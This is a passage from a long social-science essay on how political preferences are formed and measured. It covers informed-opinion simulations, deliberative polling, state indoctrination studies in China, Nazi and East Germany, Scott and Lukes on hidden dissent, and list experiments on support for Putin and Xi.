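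Informed Americans were more left-wing on some policies and more right-wing on others. Althaus, quoted in the blog post *Opinions of the Politically Informed*, reports that fully informed opinion is more progressive on many social questions but more conservative about the scope of government, preferring market solutions. On foreign policy, it favours more involvement abroad but is slightly more dovish about military power. This mixture makes it less likely that the knowledge score just measures support for one party. But it also looks rather like the outlook of comfortable, educated people, and although the regression compares people with the same measured traits, such as income and schooling, it cannot adjust for differences that the survey never recorded.

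A general quiz may also miss the facts that matter for a particular decision. Somebody can know who the Speaker of the House is and not know how much the government spends on foreign aid. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, studied facts such as foreign aid's share of the budget and whether crime was rising or falling. In part of the research he gave the facts to people chosen at random, so that they did not otherwise differ systematically from those who did not receive them. He found that many Americans held views they would not have held if they had known such facts, and that measures of general knowledge did not capture this effect. The facts made the most difference to people who already knew a lot about politics, so even the informed voters on whom Bartels and Althaus based their predictions were missing information that would have changed their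 minds.

People may also fill in missing facts themselves. Emily Thorson, a political scientist interviewed in *The impact of policy misinformation* (Grossmann, 2024), found that because the media report so little about existing policy, Americans invent details that fit what they think they already know. Correcting these false beliefs can help people judge proposals for change. Such beliefs can shape what people want even when nobody set out to deceive them.

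### Informing real people

Another approach is to inform actual citizens and ask them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to meet for a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree with each other. They do not have to reach agreement, and at the end they privately answer the original questions again.

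The first such poll took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions* describes how 301 people from a national sample spent two days discussing crime and questioning experts and representatives of the three main British parties. Fishkin reported that the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. In California in 2011, more than 400 voters spent a weekend discussing taxes, term limits and government spending, and many changed their answers, according to KPBS's *Informed Californians Change Mind On Taxes*.

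In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for America in One Room, an event where they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The researchers put the same questions to a control group that did not attend, to separate the effect of the event from that of the month's news. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. On the most divisive proposals, the parties mostly moved closer together.

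These large changes were observed in actual people rather than calculated with an equation, but critics doubt that information caused them. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people whose status and calm manner of speaking make others listen to them. Cass Sunstein warned that groups of like-minded people tend to talk one another into more extreme positions. Fishkin's mixed groups, moderators and private questionnaires are meant to prevent these problems, and the convergence in Texas suggests that they can. But some participants may have softened their views because they spent days among polite strangers from the other party.

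One deliberative poll tested part of this question in New Haven, the city Dahl had studied. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss the local airport first and then how towns should share tax revenue, while the other half discussed the topics in the opposite order. They surveyed everyone between the two discussions to measure the effect of each topic separately. Discussion changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing, which few people had thought much about, but only slightly on the airport, which residents had argued about for years. This is good evidence that discussion can cause the change in opinions. It also suggests that a weekend of discussion changes opinions most when people had hardly formed a preference beforehand.

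Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied simulation and deliberative polling to the same respondents. Both methods showed that political awareness strongly affected opinion on a range of prominent issues, which makes it hard to maintain that ignorance doesn't matter. But the two methods may still give different estimates of what people would think if they were better informed, and a claim about what Gary's residents would have wanted requires those estimates to match.

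### Cause and neutrality

All these methods assume that knowledge causes the difference between informed and uninformed opinion. This is a strong assumption in the simulations, because people's knowledge was not randomly assigned. Suppose the informed workers in the example belong to a union that taught them about politics, and they support the proposal out of loyalty to the union. Giving the other workers the same facts would not make them loyal, and their support might stay at 40 per cent. Matthew Levendusky's *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011) compared informed and uninformed voters more carefully than earlier studies had, and found much smaller effects of information. Randomized studies like Gilens's avoid the problem, but they can test only a few facts at a time.

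People also learn about politics from politicians they already support. In the 2000 presidential campaign, voters' choices matched their views on privatizing Social Security, the public pension system. Gabriel Lenz found, as Bartels reports, that most of these voters had learned their favourite candidate's position and adopted it, rather than choosing a candidate based on the issue. In a regression, these voters would count as informed people whose knowledge had improved their judgement.

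The methods also assume that the information is neutral, but general political knowledge often isn't. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. Bartels notes that such misperceptions are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed. They pay more attention to politics and so hear more of what their own party would like to be true. In a deliberative poll, somebody has to choose the topics, the experts and the briefing papers. Letting opponents check the papers helps with matters they disagree about, but doesn't protect against mistakes they share. There is no such check if people get their facts from a single source with its own aim, such as a government, a company or an AI system.

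In Gary, briefing papers might have given equal space to lung disease and to the risk that the mill would close. But if nobody outside US Steel could check what a clean-up would cost, even a balanced discussion would have relied on the company's figures. A simulation would have had the same weakness, because it compares informed residents with uninformed ones, and a belief that both groups had taken from the company would not appear as an effect of ignorance.

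## How far states have formed their citizens' preferences

Crenson could not show that US Steel had changed what the people of Gary wanted, partly because he could not compare them with similar people the company had not influenced. Governments sometimes make such comparisons possible unintentionally, as when a ministry introduces a textbook in one province a few years before another, or when hills block a broadcast from reaching one district. Economists and political scientists have used these differences to estimate how much schools, broadcasters and censors change what people believe and want. Governments also tend to write down what they want citizens to think, so researchers can check whether opinion moved in that direction.

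### New textbooks in China

In the early 2000s the Chinese government rewrote its high-school politics textbooks. Officials wanted students to believe that the state followed the law, to value China's own form of democracy and its economic system, to feel part of a nation that included its ethnic minorities, and to care about the environment. One of the writers called the politics textbook "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students". Provinces adopted the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, each starting with its entering high-school class, so pupils a year apart in the same school could study different books.

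Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. A direct comparison between users of the old and new books would have misled them, because the students with new books were younger and came from provinces that had switched early. They used a method called difference in differences, which treats each student's attitude as a sum:

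attitude = province effect + entry-year effect + β × new textbook + individual variation

Here "new textbook" is 1 for students who used the new book and 0 for the others. The province effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the entry-year effect accounts for changes that reached the whole country. β is the effect of the book after accounting for both. If trust in officials rose by 0.3 points from one entry year to the next in a province that switched books, and by 0.1 points in a province that did not, β would be the difference, 0.2.

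Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They were more likely to see China as democratic, but also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. These are modest changes for any one student, but the government made them in millions of students at once.

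Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which count only the people who were available to be persuaded:

persuasion rate = effect ÷ share who would not otherwise have held the view

Across the survey questions, the book won over a median of 8 per cent of the students who would not otherwise have held a given view. For example, if 40 per cent of students would have held a view anyway and the book raised this to 44.8 per cent, it won over 4.8 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 8 per cent. For comparison, the researchers cite estimates of 3 to 8 per cent for the American television channel Fox News.

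The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, although neither effect was statistically significant. Students with the new book were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they were no more or less active in politics.

Some students may have given the answers they had learned for exams, or hidden their real views. However, few questions resembled exam questions, answers were spread across the whole scale, and the more cautious students did not show larger effects. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the book had not made students more trusting in general. Fewer than one in five of the students invited to the online survey answered it. A later survey on paper, completed by 78 per cent of those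 approached, gave broadly similar results on officials and the economy but did not confirm the finding about unrestrained democracy. Peking University's students are also unusual. They had learned their textbooks exceptionally well, which may make the estimates too high for other young people, but they also have a reputation for liberal views, which may make the estimates too low.

It is less clear what kind of change this was. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about China's local elections. Some may have thought China more democratic because they had learned about institutions that exist, without any change in their values.

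### Nazi schools

The Nazis had far more ambitious plans for the young. Teachers taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum, and the Hitler Youth, which children had to join, continued the lessons outside school. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They classified people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

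About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. After allowing for differences in education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the gap at 5.8 percentage points. People born in the 1920s also held more hostile views on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be extreme. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical had died in the war.

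Nazi schooling had an effect even in places with no record of antisemitic voting, but the effect was larger where it confirmed what many adults already thought. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood for parliament, and in some districts they won more than 40 per cent of the vote. The estimates imply that in a town where these parties had won nothing, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had won 10 per cent, the difference was about 8 points.

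Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect to schools and youth organisations, because the number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town made no difference to it. They infer this by elimination. Every German child went to a Nazi school, so there is no German comparison group. Those born in the 1930s also experienced bombing, defeat and hunger at an early age, but these hardships alone would not explain why the effect varied with how places had voted in 1912.

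### The ban on German in American schools

A government can also strengthen the loyalty it is trying to remove. Before the First World War, many children of German immigrants in the American Midwest had lessons in German. The war turned public opinion against German culture, and in 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned the language from elementary schools. Legislators wanted these children to think of themselves only as Americans.

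Vasiliki Fouka studied the ban's effects on German-Americans in *Backlash* (2020). She compared those young enough to be in school during the ban with older ones, then compared this difference with the same difference in neighbouring states without such laws. Those who had gone to school under the ban were more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their children distinctly German names. They were also less likely to volunteer for the American armed forces in the Second World War. These measures are stronger than survey answers, because a marriage or a child's name is a long-term commitment, while people may answer a survey to please the interviewer.

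States that banned German may also have been more hostile to Germans in other ways. Comparing age groups within a state accounts for much of this, since adults there lived with the same hostility but had already left school. It would not account for hostility that especially affected children. A likely explanation for the result, which counts as negative power under Dahl's formula, is that parents who saw the school attacking their culture did more to teach it at home.

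### Forty-five years in East Germany

East Germans lived until 1990 under a Communist government that ran the schools, the press and most of the economy. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) asked whether living under that government had changed what people expected from the state. They used a large survey that asked the same people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care.

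In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that this was wholly or mostly the state's job. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution* compares several groups with West Germans in the same year. On support for the unemployed, East Germans who had stayed in the East differed from West Germans by more than immigrants from Turkey or Poland did.

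About a quarter of the gap reflected self-interest, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the rest to Communism, although they could not separate the effect of deliberate indoctrination from that of being used to a state that provided everything. They found that East Germans were more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. This was official doctrine, but East Germans could also reasonably have concluded it from living through the collapse of their country.

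Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that the division of Germany was not a clean experiment, because the two parts already differed before the Second World War and a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave, in which case those who stayed would have been more favourable to it even if Communism had changed nobody's mind.

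Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, reply that the gap is wider among people who lived under the two systems for longer. In the 1997 and 2002 surveys, East Germans born after 1975 were 3 to 11 points more favourable to the state than West Germans of the same age, depending on the question. Among those born by 1930, the difference was 21 to 49 points. Individual East Germans also moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002, which would not have happened if the gap came only from who had left the East before 1961. These findings answer the point about migration well, but they do not rule out the hardships of the 1990s as an explanation. The surveys first included these questions seven years after reunification, and older workers who lost their jobs in the 1990s had the least chance of finding new ones. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* controls for regional unemployment,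 which reduces the gap but does not close it.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had expected East and West Germans to agree within 20 to 40 years of reunification. But by 2017 the gap had narrowed only a little further, mostly because older people had died and younger ones had replaced them in the survey. East Germans were still almost 10 points more favourable to state provision for the sick, and at the recent pace they would need another 98 years to agree with West Germans.

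Even East Germans who had opposed the regime favoured state provision more than West Germans did in 1997, significantly so on four of the five questions. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln identified these opponents from the survey's 2018 questions about life before 1990, counting those who said they had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. People can evidently reject a government and keep preferences they formed under it. They can also want the state to provide without trusting it. *How to explain the German East–West divide* reports that East Germans trust state institutions less than West Germans do. Researchers commonly trace this to East Germans' feeling that reunification left them at a disadvantage.

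### Radio and television

Radio reception varies from place to place for reasons that have little to do with the listeners, such as the distance to a transmitter and the hills in between. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses these differences to compare German districts before and after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

Before the Nazis controlled German radio, its news favoured the democratic government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. The effect reversed within weeks of the Nazis taking over the broadcasts, in time for the March 1933 election. This reversal is strong evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered, because any lasting difference between districts with good and bad reception would have pushed the vote the same way before and after the takeover. Radio later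 helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had a long history. Where it had been weak, the broadcasts made people less hostile to Jews than they would have been without a radio. Voigtländer and Voth found no difference between towns with many radios and towns with few, but they studied what children of the period believed sixty years later, while Adena and colleagues studied what people did in the 1930s. The two results are compatible because propaganda may lead people to denounce others at the time without changing their attitudes permanently.

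Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found another backlash in Croatia, where villagers near the border could pick up Serbian state radio. The programmes were meant for Serbs and were often hostile to Croats. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), they report that villages with good reception voted more heavily for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti.

*Opium for the Masses* (2009), by Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller, found that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life in the East and more supportive of the regime. This is the opposite of what we would expect if information from abroad undermines dictatorships. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden, in the south-east, lived too far from the transmitters, and other East Germans called the area the valley of the clueless. Kern and Hainmueller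 compared the two groups using surveys from the late 1980s that the East German authorities had kept secret.

Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that Western films and serials made evenings in a dull country more bearable. Applications to emigrate fit this explanation, since they were more common around Dresden, which lacked reception, than in regions that had it. Access to Western television was not random, and Dresden may have differed from other regions in ways the surveys did not record. Still, the finding is strong evidence against the assumption that people who can see an alternative will turn against what they have.

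Western television affected what East Germans wanted to buy. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), found that after reunification people from areas with reception spent no more in total than those from the Dresden area, but spent more on the kinds of goods that Western channels had advertised heavily. The same programmes could change viewers' tastes while leaving them more content with the political system.

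### Access to uncensored news

Unlike people in the Dresden area, who had no choice about what they missed, Chinese internet users can often get round the government's blocks with software that is fairly easy to find. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who both worked on the textbook study, gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free use of such software for 18 months and compared them with students who did not receive it.

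Access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never activated the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about stories in foreign news, and these students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the censors had suppressed, came to trust the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They told their roommates some of what they knew, but Chen and Yang calculated that news would spread too slowly this way to threaten the censorship system.

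An observer using the presumption of Bachrach and Baratz would have concluded that the students with access had no complaint about censorship, since they could read foreign news and chose not to. But a few months of small payments changed that preference, and it stayed changed when the students were again free to ignore the news. They seem to have mistakenly believed that foreign news was worth little to them, rather than having a settled taste against it. It is harder to say whether censorship caused this mistake, because many young people in countries with a free press also ignore foreign news, and the experiment included no one who had grown up without censorship.

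### Propaganda that need not convince anyone

Much official propaganda seems too crude for anyone to believe. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that it can still show a government's strength, because filling every newspaper, classroom and street with slogans takes money and organisation. Citizens who laugh at the slogans may still conclude that resistance would be hopeless.

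The argument depends on cost. A campaign can distinguish strong governments from weak ones only if

cost to a strong government < gain from looking strong < cost to a weak government

If a weak government could put on the same display, citizens would learn nothing from it about the government's strength. Absurd content doesn't weaken the signal and may even strengthen it, since making people sit through something they find ridiculous takes more control than offering them something they enjoy.

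Huang surveyed Chinese university students, who have to take courses in political education. Those who knew more of the official messages were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it able to keep order and less willing to join in dissent. This kind of survey cannot show which came first, since students who already thought the state strong may have studied its doctrines harder. Huang's later experiments, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), are better evidence. People who saw heavy-handed propaganda thought less of the regime but were also less willing to protest.

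These results need not contradict those of Cantoni and colleagues, whose students did come to trust officials more. A government can use both carefully written textbooks and slogans, but they involve different kinds of power. The textbook changed what students thought, as Lukes's third dimension requires, while the slogans worked like a threat and left people's wants unchanged. Quiet streets alone would not show which had succeeded.

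### When indoctrination works

Youth seems to help a state form preferences, but it is not essential. Some of the Germans whom Voigtländer and Voth studied were only six when the war ended, and psychologists have found that preschool children favour their own group over others. The Chinese students were in their teens. Yet the widest gap between East and West Germans was among people who were at least 15 when the Communist period began. Either adults also adapt if they live under a system for long enough, or the shock of losing it affected them more. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of age from that of length of exposure, because the two were correlated in each country.

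The evidence about prior belief is more consistent. Governments seem to be better at strengthening an existing prejudice than at reversing one. Nazi schools and Nazi radio both had their largest effects where antisemitism was already common. Radio backfired where antisemitism was rare, and the ban on German provoked people who valued the language. The Chinese reform is a partial exception, since the textbook had much the same effect on students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party as on others. But most of the textbook's messages concerned matters that teenagers had probably thought little about, and in that respect they resemble the tax question in the New Haven deliberative poll.

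Control of rival media matters less than one might expect. The Chinese students had internet access, and the textbook affected those who used foreign media no less than the others. Chen and Yang's results suggest that this is because most people do not look for news unless someone has given them a reason to want it. Parents are a more serious rival. Among Germans born in the 1990s, after the East German state had gone, those with at least one Eastern parent were more in favour of state provision for families and the old, while being born in the East made no measurable difference by itself. A state that wins over one generation can therefore rely on it to pass on those preferences to the next, but a state that antagonises parents, as Ohio did, has to compete with their influence at home.

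All these cases come from a few countries that happened to create useful comparisons. *Varieties of Indoctrination* (2024), by Anja Neundorf and colleagues, introduces a dataset of expert ratings of politicised schooling and media in 160 countries since 1945. Researchers can use it to study which kinds of government invest in indoctrination, and when. But the ratings describe what governments do, so researchers still need surveys or evidence of behaviour to find out whether citizens come to agree.

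### Baselines and interests

Each of these estimates compares two groups, and in most cases a government had shaped both. The Chinese students in the comparison group had studied an older official textbook, so β measures the effect of revising the state's message. The total effect of twelve years of official schooling could be much larger. West Germans had also spent 45 years in a system with its own schools, advertising and assumptions about self-reliance. Comparing them with East Germans shows that the two systems produced different preferences, but not which population moved further from what it would otherwise have wanted. Benton's objection about third parties applies here too.

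The designs also do not show that the new preferences were bad for the people who acquired them. Greater trust in officials is a mistake if the officials are corrupt but a benefit if they have become more honest. The East German case especially challenges the assumption that indoctrination must work against people's interests. By 1997 East Germans had lived with both kinds of welfare state, while most West Germans had lived with only one. Connolly's test relies on experience of both policies, so by that test the East Germans were the better judges, even though a dictatorship had taught them to value what they chose.

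The Nazi case is less simple than it looks, because Lukes's 1974 definition concerns the interests of the pupils themselves, and the main victims of antisemitism were other people. Some of those pupils did suffer for what they had learned. Voigtländer and Voth point out that many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, whose losses were exceptionally high, and that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places with more antisemitic activity. If their schooling led them to volunteer, many of them died as a result, and we only have to accept that it is bad for a young man to die to judge that this was against their interests.

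## Whether the quiet are convinced or only careful

Citizens who don't protest may be convinced by their government or only afraid of it. Labourers and tenants who seem to accept their position may also be either convinced or afraid. Lukes thought that power could keep such people from noticing their real interests, but James Scott thought that they are usually well aware of them and have good reasons to hide it.

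### What the poor said in Sedaka

In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott describes a rice-growing village of 70 households in the Malaysian state of Kedah, where he lived for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980. He gave it the pseudonym Sedaka. Farmers there had begun growing two crops a year in 1972, and the rich had become richer while the poor had not. In 1976 combine harvesters arrived and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work available to smallholders and landless labourers.

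The poor were careful to conform in front of their richer neighbours, but among themselves they gossiped about them, gave them rude nicknames and called them stingy. They had tried to stop the combine harvesters and failed, and they told Scott that protest made no difference. Scott took this as a realistic judgement by people who had to adapt to the machines but did not approve of them.

Nobody in Sedaka talked about land reform, since neither the political parties nor the agricultural officials had ever suggested it. When Scott raised the subject, almost all the smallholders were enthusiastic. Many said that 10 relong of rice land, about seven acres, would be enough for a well-off family to live on. An observer who counted complaints would have concluded that the smallholders accepted the distribution of land. Scott compares them to French peasants in 1788, who probably already resented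 the people living in the châteaux they would sack a year later, even though they weren't yet discussing the châteaux.

This is striking evidence, though a sympathetic visitor's question can create an opinion as well as reveal one, and it is easy to agree that rich people should have less land. The villagers' private bitterness about large landowners is a better sign that they had a grievance before Scott arrived. But they expressed it in terms the rich also used. Landowners had always justified their position by the help they gave, and the poor accused them of no longer helping. They demanded work and tenancies and hardly ever questioned property rights. Scott argues that any ideology that justifies privilege has to include a promise to the people below, which gives them grounds for complaint when it is broken. This explains well how people can protest without rejecting the system. It is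 also compatible with Lukes's view, because people who ask a landlord to be more generous may have accepted that he should be the landlord.

### Public and hidden transcripts

Scott extended the argument to slaves, serfs and Untouchables in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He called what subordinate and powerful people say and do in each other's presence the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what subordinate people say and do out of sight of the powerful, in places such as slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. Historians mostly have records of the public transcript, in which slaves and serfs appear to endorse their position. Occasionally subordinate people voice the hidden transcript to the powerful. A historian of Virginia found, for example, that slaves who got drunk and spoke to their masters were invariably bold or impudent.

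Scott distinguished two theories of false consciousness. In the thick version, people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they only think it is natural and unavoidable. As Lukes quotes him, "The thick theory claims consent; the thin theory settles for resignation." The thick theory fits an Untouchable who believes she deserves her rank because of sins in a past life, and the thin theory fits one who thinks her rank is undeserved but that castes will always exist.

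Scott rejected both for the systems he studied. People do not consider something just merely because they cannot avoid it. Peasants curse even the weather and perform rituals to change it. People can also imagine a different society without having seen one. At carnival in Catholic Europe and at Holi in India, people of low rank mock those above them, and ranks are briefly reversed. Many peasant revolts drew on prophecies of a world without rich or poor. Such revolts were frequent and nearly always failed, so Scott concluded that if peasants misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

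He allowed that people may come to accept their subordination as legitimate under two narrow conditions. One is that they have a prospect of rising or escaping, so that they may later benefit from the arrangement. The other is that they have nowhere to talk freely, as in some prisons, thought-reform camps and psychiatric wards. Even in Nazi concentration camps, where guards controlled almost every waking minute, only some prisoners came to accept their oppressors' moral authority.

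Scott thought neither condition held under slavery, serfdom or caste. But the prospect of rising is common elsewhere. Most employees of a modern company can hope for promotion, and most parents can hope that school will help their children do better than they did. Scott's exception could therefore cover much of the population of a rich democracy, where Lukes most wanted to apply his theory.

### Defeat in an Appalachian valley

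In Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, a British-owned company called the American Association held most of the land and coal. John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) asks why the valley's people, who were poor despite its coal, so seldom challenged the company. Gaventa used all three of Lukes's dimensions of power to study the company's history alongside that of the miners. The company and its allies had won the early conflicts over land and labour. Those victories made it easier to keep issues off the agenda later, and after repeated defeats people stopped trying. Gaventa considered their resignation "not irrational", because they had learned it from experience.

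Defeat may change only what people expect. A miner who has seen strikes broken and strikers evicted has learned something true about his chances, but he may want higher wages as much as ever. His resignation becomes a mistake if the company weakens and he still assumes it will win. His resignation can also deepen. He may stop discussing wages with his neighbours, raise children who never hear the grievance, and eventually stop thinking of low pay as something anyone has done to him. Lukes's argument depends on this last stage, which is hard to document because each step towards it leaves fewer complaints on record.

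Scott was unsure how to classify the valley. In 1985 he cited Gaventa's miners as people who were resigned but did not approve. Five years later he conceded that the study supported both the thick and the thin theory. Gaventa has since put more weight on dissent. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – revisited* (2019), he complains that commentators who use cultural stereotypes to explain Appalachian support for Donald Trump overlook widespread resistance in the region, past and present.

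Lukes replied to Scott that hidden dissent in some places does not show that it exists everywhere. Scott had chosen societies ruled by open force, where people had most reason to pretend, and places where they could talk among themselves. When he had no evidence from behind the scenes, he presumed that compliance was tactical, which was the point in dispute. Lukes also saw no reason why the same person could not comply tactically in some matters and from conviction in others. A servant might mock her employer in the kitchen and still believe that women should obey their husbands. The reply is a convincing defence of the possibility of third-dimensional power, but it gives no cases of it. Lukes and Scott each relied on a default interpretation of silence, which is not evidence for either view.

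In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that ruling ideas mainly bind the rulers. Medieval peasants took little interest in Church doctrine, but landowning families needed shared rules about marriage, legitimacy and inheritance to keep their estates together. English workers after 1850 accepted capitalism as a fact without approving of it. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of an earlier article by Abercrombie and Turner, gives their evidence that subordinate classes do not share the dominant ideology. In Sedaka, too, the ideal of generosity had obliged rich farmers to lend, give and employ. But a medieval church could reach far fewer people than a modern school system can, and the Chinese textbook reform changed what ordinary students thought.

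### Why revolutions surprise people

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating in public a preference one does not hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why nobody anticipates some revolutions. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each will join a protest only once a certain number of others have, and that threshold is lower for people who hate the government more, fear punishment less, or find it harder to lie. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences suffer for it, some more than others.

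A small example shows how this produces surprises. Suppose eight workers have these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

The first worker protests alone. Nobody else will join until two people are protesting, so the protest stays at one. Now suppose a policeman insults one of the workers whose threshold is 2, lowering her threshold to 1. She joins the first protester, which makes two. The other worker with a threshold of 2 then joins, which makes three, and so on until all eight are protesting, even though only one worker's feelings changed, and only slightly.

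Under Kuran's theory, calm is not proof of consent, but it is also unsafe to infer from a sudden revolution how many people had privately opposed the old order for years. The revolution shows only that many were willing to abandon it. The last worker to join the strike may have been fairly content until the other seven went out, and once a government has fallen, its former supporters have a reason to say that they always hated it.

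*In Search of Self-Censorship* notes that direct evidence of preference falsification in dictatorships is limited and mixed. In one study it cites, Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang compared Chinese citizens' answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions about the regime. After a political purge in their area, the two sets of answers diverged, which suggests some people had become more careful about what they said.

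### Asking how many, but not which

A list experiment lets people express a dangerous opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I like football", and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the president". Everyone says how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

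Suppose five people see three harmless statements and give the answers 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1.2. Five others see the same statements plus the one about the president, and answer 2, 2, 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.8. Because chance decided who saw which list, the groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, apart from luck. The estimate of support is therefore

1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, or 60 per cent

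Nobody can tell whether the person who answered 3 supports the president. An answer of 0 or 4 on the longer list would reveal this, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people will accept or reject as a complete set. With only ten people, the estimate would be nearly worthless. Even with 1,600, it is usually uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, because people's varying answers to the harmless statements add noise.

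Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the method in Russia in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). In January 2015 one group said how many of three politicians they supported, and the other group's list also included Vladimir Putin. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies 81 per cent support for Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him, so few people seemed to be lying.

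Later surveys found much larger gaps. To check the method, Frye and colleagues also asked about people whom Russians could safely like or dislike, such as Fidel Castro and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Politician | Date | Support when asked directly | Support by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
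| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Alexei Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

The 2021 list experiments put support for Putin about 20 percentage points lower than direct questions did, but this does not prove that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. The lists also gave lower support for Castro and Brezhnev, and the gap for Brezhnev was just as large, though Russians had no obvious reason to fake admiration for him. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, an error called artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues think Putin was most likely about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. If deflation affected every name equally, Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just imprisoned, was considerably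 more popular than people admitted. But if it varied between politicians, the lists cannot show how popular any of them was.

Support for Putin remained between 85 and 87 per cent in 2024 when people were asked directly (iStories, 2024). A list experiment cannot correct for people who refuse to take part, and in June 2022 fewer than half of those approached agreed to be interviewed.

The gaps in China are larger still. In two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, about 94 per cent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, compared with between 65 and 70 per cent in the list experiment. More than 85 per cent said directly that China's system of government was best, compared with just over 50 per cent in the list experiment. Only 8 per cent of people who would not protest chose fear as their reason when asked directly, but the list experiment implied that fear kept nearly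 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting. The researchers regard their figures for support as upper limits, since people may have worried that the government was monitoring their answers online. Earlier work had found less falsification. Using a face-to-face survey from 2012 and 2013, the political scientist Wenfang Tang put the gap in trust in the central government at only about 4 points.

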